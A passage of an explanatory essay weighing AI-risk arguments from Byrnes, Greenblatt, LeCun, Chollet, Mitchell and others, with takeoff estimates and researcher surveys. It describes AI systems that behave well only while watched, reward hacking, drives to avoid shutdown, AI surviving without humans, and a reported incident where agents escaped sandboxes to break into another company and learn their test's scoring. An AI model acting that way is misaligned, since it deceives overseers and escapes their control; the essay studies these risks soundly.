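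Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the most detailed reply, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that a weaker version of any new method will come before the complete one. The weaker version will probably need far more computing power, and its makers will probably combine it with language models. He therefore expects somebody with a large data centre to have a less efficient system that automates much of AI research long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He added that a simple core does not guarantee quick progress, since today's language models took many years of research even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

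Greenblatt also questioned the analogy with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human players. He estimated that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely human players differ in skill). If a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it, the gap is 5.5, which he estimated would take 30 to 300 times as much computation to close. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase near the level of the best people. At that rate, closing the same gap would take 10 to the power 5.5 ÷ 1.2, or nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

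Byrnes answered that language models are like the fairly good Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, and the new method is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, if so, language models will do a substantial part of human work before the new method overtakes them. That is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that superintelligence will appear in a world much like today's, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research adds to the difficulty.

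Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. Engineers who had found a few of them would have a weak or very expensive AGI and would still need years to find the rest. Somebody replied that the steam engine also developed gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Both arguments are plausible, and which applies depends on whether researchers invent the method step by step or reconstruct it from the brain. Byrnes leans towards reconstruction. He thinks that once people understand the brain's algorithm in outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will supply the details.

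Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He counted the enormous investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted it, but only by a factor of about two to one. Someone who began 90 per cent sure of a sudden takeoff would still be about 82 per cent sure after taking the investment into account.

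### Cheap training and what it would rule out

Byrnes guesses that training with the new method will take a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that GPT-4 needed, or 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in 2 million seconds, or 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks he expects. A single gaming card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years, whereas Byrnes suggests many months, so his figures agree only roughly.

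Byrnes bases the estimate mainly on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he set out elsewhere. He also cites Kaplan and colleagues' graph comparing transformers with LSTMs, as a case where two learning algorithms got different results from the same amount of computation. The graph shows that the choice of algorithm matters, but the gap is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, and governments could miss it even if they inspected every large data centre. He doesn't expect governments to stop the earlier research either, because the researchers use small models and publish their results openly. He worries that campaigns against language models may even encourage this research, because a researcher who wants to replace language models can agree with the campaigners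 and present the replacement as more controllable or easier to interpret. The same worry would apply to Bengio's and Sutskever's hope that a missing idea will make AI both more capable and safer.

Testing would also be less useful, because a brain-like system would keep learning while it worked. It might fail a test of some dangerous skill and then acquire the skill the following week. Byrnes also sees little prospect of using such systems for safety research. He thinks that by the time they were good enough to contribute, they would find it much easier to finish inventing superintelligence than to work out how to make it safe.

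Readers argued at length about whether an AI like this could survive without people. One thought that if it killed everybody, the electricity grid would fail within days, and the AI with it. Byrnes asked this reader to imagine a very clever AI on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could scavenge more chips and panels, run more copies of itself and slowly rebuild industry. The reader accepted that this could work if the AI did not need the grid. The question matters because an AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, which would give them longer to notice a problem.

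### No language models, no hurry?

Some readers took Byrnes's scepticism as good news. One wrote that the success of language models was the only reason anyone expected AGI soon. This reader argued that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, if there is one, so without language models people could breathe "a big sigh of relief".

Another commenter replied that computing has recently become cheap enough to change the odds. A training run with as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many more people will then be able to test ideas at that scale. The commenter did not think this alone put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 per cent.

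Byrnes supports his estimate of 5 to 25 years for AGI by arguing that fields can move quickly. Language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012. These examples show that five years can be enough, but not that it is likely, and he says that nobody knows when the next method will come. He cares more about the point that AGI would call for planning now even if it were 25 years away, as climate change and pensions do. That is a good answer to somebody who thinks a distant danger needs no attention, but his estimate still has little support.

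### Reward in place of imitation

Byrnes agrees with most safety researchers that the language models of 2025 were not secretly plotting against anyone. He thinks they were mostly nice because they imitated people, and that brain-like AGI will lack this advantage.

In *Foom & Doom 2* he gives the example of a man, Ahmed, queuing for ice cream. Someone watching him learns that queuing there gets people ice cream, but this makes the watcher want to queue only if they already like ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looks sad, but those feelings come from innate social drives. A mind without those drives would treat Ahmed as one more fact about its surroundings, to use or ignore. It could understand perfectly well what he wants without caring about it, just as hunters work out what an animal wants before they kill it.

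A brain-like AGI would get its desires from reinforcement learning, with a reward function that its makers write as code. If people reward a system for behaving well, they also reward it for misbehaving when they don't notice. Byrnes expects a capable system to learn this, so it would behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. He therefore still worries about machines that follow the letter of their instructions but not the intent, a fear that many researchers dropped once chatbots could understand ordinary requests. He cites a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose.

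Language models also go through reinforcement learning, and Byrnes uses a set of pie charts to explain why it did less harm there at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a model learns from text, 50 of its every 100 tendencies are reliably nice, 5 are nice only until betrayal is to its advantage, and 45 are neither. Training on people's ratings removes most of the 45. The reliable and treacherous tendencies look the same, so this training leaves both, still at a ratio of ten to one. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks then rewards success by whatever means, which he expects to increase the treacherous share. A brain-like AGI would start without the 50 reliably nice tendencies.

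Byrnes argues that a method good enough to produce AGI could produce an AI that pursues a strange goal competently. In the post, he imagines the objection that a language model pushed too hard towards a high rating usually produces harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. He replies that this holds only because present reinforcement learning works badly outside games and similar settings.

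Byrnes's argument is strongest for a system that learns from reward alone, and developers may have good reasons not to build one. Greenblatt expects them to mix imitation into any new method because human data would make it useful sooner. That would slow the takeoff, and it might also bring in some of the decency that Byrnes credits to human text. Byrnes thinks the mixture would work worse, just as a brain module that made someone repeat whatever they had heard in the same situation would interfere with their understanding. Greenblatt answered that developers need only find some way to benefit from human data, and that people also learn a great deal from each other.

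Byrnes thinks language models could reach AGI only with much more reinforcement learning and the ability to keep learning on the job. Those are the features he fears in brain-like AGI, so this route to AGI does not reassure him. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this prediction, since the agents broke into another company to find out how their test was scored, but it does not show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

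### Could it be kind?

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like machine could turn out as kind as a person, since on his account people also learn from reward and most of them are not ruthless. He is trying to find out how, but he does not expect it to happen by itself. He thinks human kindness depends on particular features of the brain's reward function, which would take perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are. An AGI could have the cortex's learning algorithm without these features, much as a psychopath can be intelligent and understand other people's feelings without caring about them.

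Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem. In Yudkowsky's evolution analogy, selection first produces drives such as hunger, and those drives then shape what each person wants. Byrnes expects the makers of a brain-like AGI to write the drives themselves, which removes a step at which things can go wrong. He also thinks an AI could care about how it acts as well as the results. An AI that wanted people to remain in control the whole time would have less reason to seize power than one that cared only about the distant future.

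Jeremy Gillen doubted that such preferences would last. He argued that an AI with a rule against committing murder itself might not build a successor with the same rule, whereas an AI that wants more people to live has a reason to pass that goal on. Greenblatt replied that someone who sincerely values integrity would try to build an honest successor if their employer asked for one. But this assumes that the first AI already has integrity, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would give an AI integrity.

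### After the coding agents

By the time Byrnes spoke to Shapira in February 2026, AI agents could do hours of programming work. Byrnes had not installed one, but he believed the reports and admitted that he probably would not have predicted this. He stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because the word suggests that they stop improving altogether. Chess programs keep getting better at chess, he said, without getting better at everything else. He now claims that language models will never equal people in some abilities.

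The main ability Byrnes thinks language models lack is building new ideas on top of new ideas for a long time. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its parameters, which stay fixed while it runs. Anything it has just discovered is held only in its context, the text it is currently processing. Byrnes told Shapira that a model might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but could not then absorb it, work with it for months and develop a field from it. In his thought experiment, millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. He does not think they would create a civilisation's worth of knowledge, as humanity did.

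Shapira suggested that a second program could take notes on what the model learned and retrain it every few days. Byrnes replied that companies had put exceptional effort and specialised data into coding, so people should not generalise too much from it. Later in the interview he said that language models could not keep updating their parameters with good new knowledge in an open-ended way, and that if someone did make this work, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. He therefore expects danger whether or not language models gain this ability, so their further success could hardly lower his estimate of it.

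In his other work that month, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he asks how much of the past improvement in language models came from better learning algorithms. A new method should take off slowly if a field usually needs thousands of small improvements over many years, as Greenblatt's objection implies, but it could take off suddenly if most of the gain comes with the main idea.

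Byrnes relied heavily on a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for a factor of less than 10. According to the same group's summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the total came from innovations that help more as models get larger. The transformer is the clearest example. If its advantage over the older design is ten times greater on a large model than on a small one, and models grow from the small size to the large one between two dates, someone comparing those dates will record a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody has improved the transformer.

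Byrnes concluded that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms had probably made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Much of the remaining improvement came from better data and from fitting programs to the hardware. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggested that this drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware and 8 from better data.

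These numbers are uncertain, as Byrnes acknowledged. He said he was no expert on the subject, and he raised his main estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times after readers objected. A commenter on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, thought he should also count reinforcement learning, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, but for a different quantity, the yearly fall in the computation needed to match what another model can already do. Developers who are catching up can train on the leading model's output, which Byrnes would count as better data.

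Even if his figure is right, language models did not take off suddenly, because they needed years of larger computers and better data after the main idea was in place. Byrnes answers that brain-like AGI would need little of either, so the delay would disappear. His conclusion therefore depends on this guess about training, which the history of language models cannot confirm. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that points to this work and leaves his forecast of a sudden takeoff unchanged.

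### Evidence that would count against him

In June 2025 Byrnes called existing human knowledge a natural ceiling for language models. Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 suggests that any such ceiling is high, but it does not show that a model has passed it, because the people who set the problems already had the answers. The score also does not test his narrower claim from February, because a model can solve separate problems without developing a new field over months. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in an unfamiliar setting, which is closer to what he doubts models can do, but each game is short.

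Byrnes would be wrong, by his own definition of AGI, if a language model founded a company and built it up to a billion dollars a year by itself. Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment for thousands of years, but researchers could leave a group of models in a closed environment for several months to see whether they keep building on their own discoveries. Byrnes suggested an easier test to Shapira. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and put none of it on the internet, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would use it less well than he could.

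Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff is harder to test in advance. He expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, so a lack of visible progress is consistent with both his view and the view that no such method exists. Evidence against his forecast would have to come after the method starts to work. He would be wrong if the method first succeeded only in a huge data centre, or stayed at the level of a mediocre worker for several years while hundreds of researchers tried to improve it.

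Byrnes predicts that a brain-like AGI will be ruthless, but he expects a ruthless system to behave well while people are watching, so good behaviour under observation would not refute him. To refute the prediction, researchers would need to look inside the system and identify its goals, or see it pass up a real chance to gain by betraying them when it had no reason to suspect a test.

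## Researchers who doubt scaling and are not worried

Yann LeCun agrees with Byrnes that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that a different kind of system will replace them, but he does not fear that system. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and in November 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

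Doubt about scaling cannot explain why these researchers are not worried, because Russell and Byrnes share that doubt and are worried. LeCun argues that engineers can build safety into the new design. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), an article from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that AGI is a long way off. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell also gives reasons to expect a long wait, and doubts that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack common sense. François Chollet, who wrote the programming library Keras and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" that progress will stay gradual and that intelligence alone brings little power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control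 of even very capable systems.

| Added premise | Who relies on it most | What it would lower |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | Brookings, Mitchell | The chance of AGI by a given date |
| We will see it coming | Chollet, LeCun | The chance of catastrophe, because people can respond |
| The new design will be safer | LeCun, in part Mitchell | The chance that the machine has harmful goals |
| General intelligence does not bring the power to take over | Narayanan and Kapoor, Chollet | The harm that a machine with such goals could do |

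The view is strongest when it combines these premises. If someone starts with a risk of 16 per cent and each of the four premises halves it, they end at 1 per cent. But the premises partly depend on one another. If AGI comes sooner than expected, people also have less time to notice it, refine a safe design and decide what the machine may control.

### AGI is far off

Brookings accepts most of the warning. It says that general intelligence could quickly become superintelligence, that nobody has solved alignment, and that a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal might fight people who tried to stop it. One of its examples is an agent trained to collect points in a boat-racing game, which did so by going in circles and never finished the race. Brookings differs from Russell mainly on timing. It concludes that there is "plenty of time", that more urgent harms should come first,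 and that people must eventually deal with the larger risk.

The Brookings article drew its evidence from the models of early 2025. Larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and GPT-4.5 still made up answers about 37 per cent of the time. The article also reported "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to matching an ordinary human technician at AI research. Anyone repeating that claim now would need to address Anthropic's estimate, though uncertain, of how much of its research Claude leads. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor and says that donations do not influence its authors. The article treats LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, as probably the best guide to how soon AGI will come.

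Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her argument less on the faults of particular models. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, and a year later Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. She thinks forecasters keep expecting such machines too soon because they treat each success as a step along a single path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted his brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

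Mitchell adds that researchers name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. For example, machines had beaten people on tests of "reading comprehension" but could not understand texts in general. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3. But her argument shows only that test scores are poor evidence that AGI is near. If nobody can measure how far away AGI is, it could be nearer or further than it looks.

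A researcher whose median forecast is late may also see some chance of an early arrival. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 debate in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still saw a chance of around 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, put that chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that people need a workable plan in either case.

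Brookings hopes that research on the misalignment of today's models will provide clues for the distant problem. But it also expects AGI to need other methods, and the less AGI resembles a language model, the less that research may help.

### How long is the wait for a new idea?

Scott Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten is the most direct attack on the step from "AGI needs a new idea" to "AGI is far off". If the last comparable idea is *T* years old, his rule gives the chance of waiting more than another *t* years as:

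$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

This follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than *t* exactly when that fraction is below *T*/(*T* + *t*), which has probability *T*/(*T* + *t*). Setting this probability to one half gives a median wait of *T*. Setting it to three quarters gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance within *T*/3 years.

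Alexander chooses *T* by asking how far back AGI and language models will share an ancestor. LeCun thinks AGI may use deep learning but not language models, so the missing idea is about as large as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026. Marcus would combine deep learning with something else, which suggests an advance the size of deep learning itself. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so *T* is 16. The table adds two other events from his list of landmarks:

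| Event that starts the clock | *T* in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Letting models reason at length (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

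The answer depends heavily on the choice of event. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea more basic than anything since 1967 gets a median of 2085, while someone who counts the reasoning models as a comparable advance gets 2028. The rule can't be used to choose between them, because the size of the missing idea is one of its inputs.

It also assumes that one advance is enough. Suppose AGI needs two advances, work on the second can begin only after the first, and each wait follows the rule with *T* = 9. The chance of having both within three years is then under 4 per cent instead of 25, and the median wait rises from 9 years to about 28. If researchers can look for both at once and the searches are independent, the chance within three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. Russell thinks several breakthroughs are missing, so on his view Alexander's figures are too early even if the rule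 is sound.

The rule also has little history behind it. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, as the transformer was in 2026, and the rule would have given a median wait of nine more years. By Alexander's dates, the wait for the next landmark was 34 years. The rule gives a 9/43, or 21 per cent, chance of a wait at least that long, so this case does not refute it. But an estimate from one elapsed interval is little help in predicting whether the next wait will be three years or thirty.

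Alexander considers the objection that the easy ideas are found first. He answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI research now has far more people and will soon have help from AI. He also thinks companies have little reason to pursue new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the existing alternatives, and then scaling would resume.

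Mitchell's history partly supports this. She writes that deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s but became widely useful only around 2010, with large datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Another old idea may likewise become useful on the computers that companies have recently built. But Alexander has to assume that one of the available proposals works, and LeCun's proposal may need experience of the physical world that no company has yet collected.

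Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats Chollet's older claim that OpenAI set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into large language models. If Chollet is right, part of the delay comes from the industry's focus on these models, and it could end quickly if that focus shifted. Some money is already moving to other approaches. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

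Alexander's rule therefore gives poor support for any date, but it does show that a scaling doubter who sets the danger aside as far off has to explain why the missing idea is much rarer than the transformer, or why AGI needs several such ideas in sequence. Mitchell can offer a reason, since she thinks machines lack the common sense that infants have. Even counting from 1967, however, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of the idea within 20 years.

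### We will see it coming

In a 2024 remark quoted by Brookings, LeCun said that human-level AI "is not going to be an event" and would take years, maybe decades. In June 2026, according to Observer, he told a conference in Paris that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". If he is right that progress will be gradual, people can study weak versions of such a system and correct their faults.

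Chollet gave the best reason to expect this. He accepts that systems can improve themselves, and he said in the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet* that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science. Scientists have better tools and far more colleagues than they had a century ago, yet he thinks physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Each generation of scientists also trains for longer and works in a narrower field.

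Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human institutions and the limits of human brains. He argued that every person is born having to learn from nothing, whereas an AI could copy what another AI has learned. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks, because people work to get around them.

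Yudkowsky imagined that AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but without new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run. For that to be right, waiting must take up about 2 per cent of their time now. If it took up 20 per cent, the gain could not exceed fivefold, however fast they thought. Chollet could then be right that bottlenecks would prevent an explosion, but ten years of progress would still take only about two, which could leave people little time to respond.

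Chollet also helped build ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to warn when AGI arrives. When it came out in March 2026, he said that any rapid improvement in its very low scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, Astra's results in September were real progress towards AGI.

The alarm did not produce agreement, because people had not agreed in advance what a high score would mean or what anyone should do about it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) explains that in November Dwarkesh Patel still thought current models lacked basic learning abilities, yet expected superintelligence by 2030. Gradual progress makes a warning more likely, but people also have to recognise it and act. Even the inventor may misjudge how close success is. Wilbur Wright recalled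 telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later, although one case doesn't show that such surprises are common.

### The new design will be safer

LeCun thinks that a language model is hard to control because it only produces one likely word after another. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an alternative. The machine proposes a series of actions, uses a model of the world to predict the results, and gives each result a cost. It then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, and repeats this as the situation changes. Engineers write part of the cost, and learning cannot alter that part, so it can serve as a guardrail, for instance against injuring people. LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI".

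This design has an advantage over a language model because engineers can read and edit the guardrail, and the machine checks it before every action. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes AMI Labs as aiming for systems that are "controllable and safe". LeCun has often compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by refining them over many years.

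The guardrail can only be as good as the predictions it works from. Suppose a kitchen robot has to clear a table while a child stands nearby. Its cost is the time in seconds plus 1,000 times the predicted chance of injury, and its model of the world badly underestimates the danger of a hot pan:

| Plan | Time | Predicted chance of injury | Cost the robot calculates | Cost with the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
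| Walk around the child | 60 s | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Reach over the child holding a knife | 20 s | 20% | 220 | 220 |
| Slide a hot pan past the child | 25 s | 1% (truly 20%) | 35 | 225 |

The guardrail rules out the knife, as its makers intended, but the robot still slides the pan. A more powerful search would find more such errors, as it would in a planner that relies on a language model's judgement. The makers also have to define injury in terms the machine can use. AMI's models make predictions in an abstract representation that the machine learns for itself, and this leaves out much of the detail from its sensors. Somebody therefore has to find out how an injured child appears in that representation.

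LeCun's proposal is also closer than a language model to the machine that the older warnings described. He told the Paris conference that his systems would anticipate the results of their actions, plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". A system that plans over a long period to meet a fixed objective has Omohundro's reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, unless the objective also penalizes doing so. LeCun may be right that repeated refinement can solve such problems. But engineers refined jet engines by studying failures that the rest of the world survived, so his comparison with them holds only while the machines are too weak to prevent correction, and therefore depends on the previous premise. Like Sutskever, LeCun also has a company to promote.

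Mitchell reaches a related conclusion without proposing a design. She thinks Bostrom and Russell imagine a machine that is superintelligent but lacks basic human common sense. She takes research on embodied cognition, which studies how thought depends on the body, to suggest that human intelligence is a tightly connected whole that includes emotions, desires and social knowledge. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can exist apart from them. If she is right, someone who tried to build a brilliant paperclip maker would get either a poor planner or something with concerns much more like a human's.

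This is a better objection to the orthogonality thesis than the claim that clever beings discover moral truths, because it rests on evidence about how minds work. But all the evidence comes from people and animals, and Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that the parts can be separated. Systems without bodies have since solved research problems in mathematics, so at least some of what people call intelligence does not need a body. A system with common sense could also understand what people want and still not act on it.

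Anyone reassured by her list of connected parts faces a further problem, because the list includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". A machine with those traits might well object to being switched off. Russell now fears something similar from systems that imitate people.

### Intelligence and power

Chollet's essay also disputed the idea that intelligence gives its owner control over the world. He began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, only intelligence for particular problems. As an example, he argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialized for living as an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably soon die.

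Yudkowsky replied with a rule for predicting coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of another head as:

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a chance of heads of 151/227, or about two thirds, and after a thousand heads in a row it gives 1001/1002. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would be no better than guessing, as the theorem implies. But the real world has patterns, and this rule can learn the bias of any coin, while a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance suits only a coin with that bias. People are more general than octopuses in the same practical sense, because they have worked on the Moon. The theorem does not limit what a machine could do in the real world.

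Chollet's stronger argument is that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little. He thinks human power lies mostly in books, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly alike, so differences between people reveal little about a machine with a much larger or faster mind, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that people would fail too.

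The chimpanzee example partly supports Chollet, because people needed thousands of years of accumulated culture to build a rocket, and no individual could have done it alone. But an AI could start with much of that culture, since it could read most of what people have written, and its owners could run many copies of it. Chollet is right that a mind needs resources and surroundings it can use, but that is little reason not to worry if the AI starts with access to the Internet.

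Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how much access people give AI systems. They have written sceptically about scaling, but their argument hardly depends on that scepticism, because they distinguish what a system can do from what people let it do. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around them. Caution and regulation slow adoption further in dangerous uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, so a machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maker would fail long before it controlled a factory.

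They also think people can control a system without being sure of its goals. Operators can limit its permissions, monitor what it does and keep a way to stop it, as they do with other software they don't fully trust. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument that competition will make companies careless with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo took the lead with a strong safety record, while Uber and Cruise dropped out after serious accidents.

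Their argument is strongest against the idea that a clever program automatically gains control of everything connected to it. It is weaker against a system that behaves well in minor tasks to gain more access later, since a good record would help it do so. Slow adoption also restrains an AI that acts without permission less than it restrains the people who use AI.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the proposal about permissions. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right, and the attack was far from a takeover. But Russell's warning is also about machines that cause harm while doing what people ask, and OpenAI had the money and the motive to build a better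 sandbox. LeCun thinks that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which would mean that the companies whose systems most need strict limits do not know how to impose them.

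## What surveys show about the two beliefs

Russell, Byrnes and LeCun have argued about AI in public for years, so they are a poor guide to how many other researchers doubt scaling and also fear a catastrophe. Surveys are a better guide, but their organisers usually publish totals for each question, not how many people gave a particular pair of answers. A reader has to work out from the totals at least how many people held both beliefs.

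### Concern before large models

The AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nobody had yet put forward the scaling hypothesis in its present form, so those who saw a serious risk must have had other reasons to worry.

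Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote Michie's poll as a forerunner of their own survey, which they ran between November 2012 and May 2013. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31 per cent) replied. They asked respondents to assume that a machine would one day be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The answers therefore estimate the chance of catastrophe if something like AGI is built, regardless of how or when.

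| Group | Replies | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the replies, which heavily influenced the overall figure. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. The most cited authors are probably closer to the mainstream of the field, but only 29 of them replied. Dafoe and Russell relied on this small group when they disputed Etzioni's 2016 poll.

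Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked:

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Learning rules that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Designs that join several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
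| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |

More respondents chose cognitive science than hardware, by about ten percentage points, or large datasets, by about twelve. This is consistent with few people in the field expecting size alone to be enough, but it does not measure belief in scaling. The average respondent ticked between four and five options, so many probably chose both hardware and cognitive science, and those who ticked hardware may have thought it useful but not sufficient. The third who ticked unknown methods come closest to expecting a conceptual breakthrough.

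Some respondents may also have misread the list. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said the chance of such a machine would never reach 10 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the predictions they made later in the questionnaire. They give no figures, and their one example concerns dates. A sample of 170 could also easily be too small to reveal a weak relationship. But they put the anonymous answers online, so anyone can count how many of the people who ticked unknown methods also feared a catastrophe.

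### A minimum from two totals

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) came closer to asking about both beliefs. In May and June 2022, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, it asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a list of statements. The analysis covered 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of all who had done so. The sample leaned towards the United States, which had 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association.

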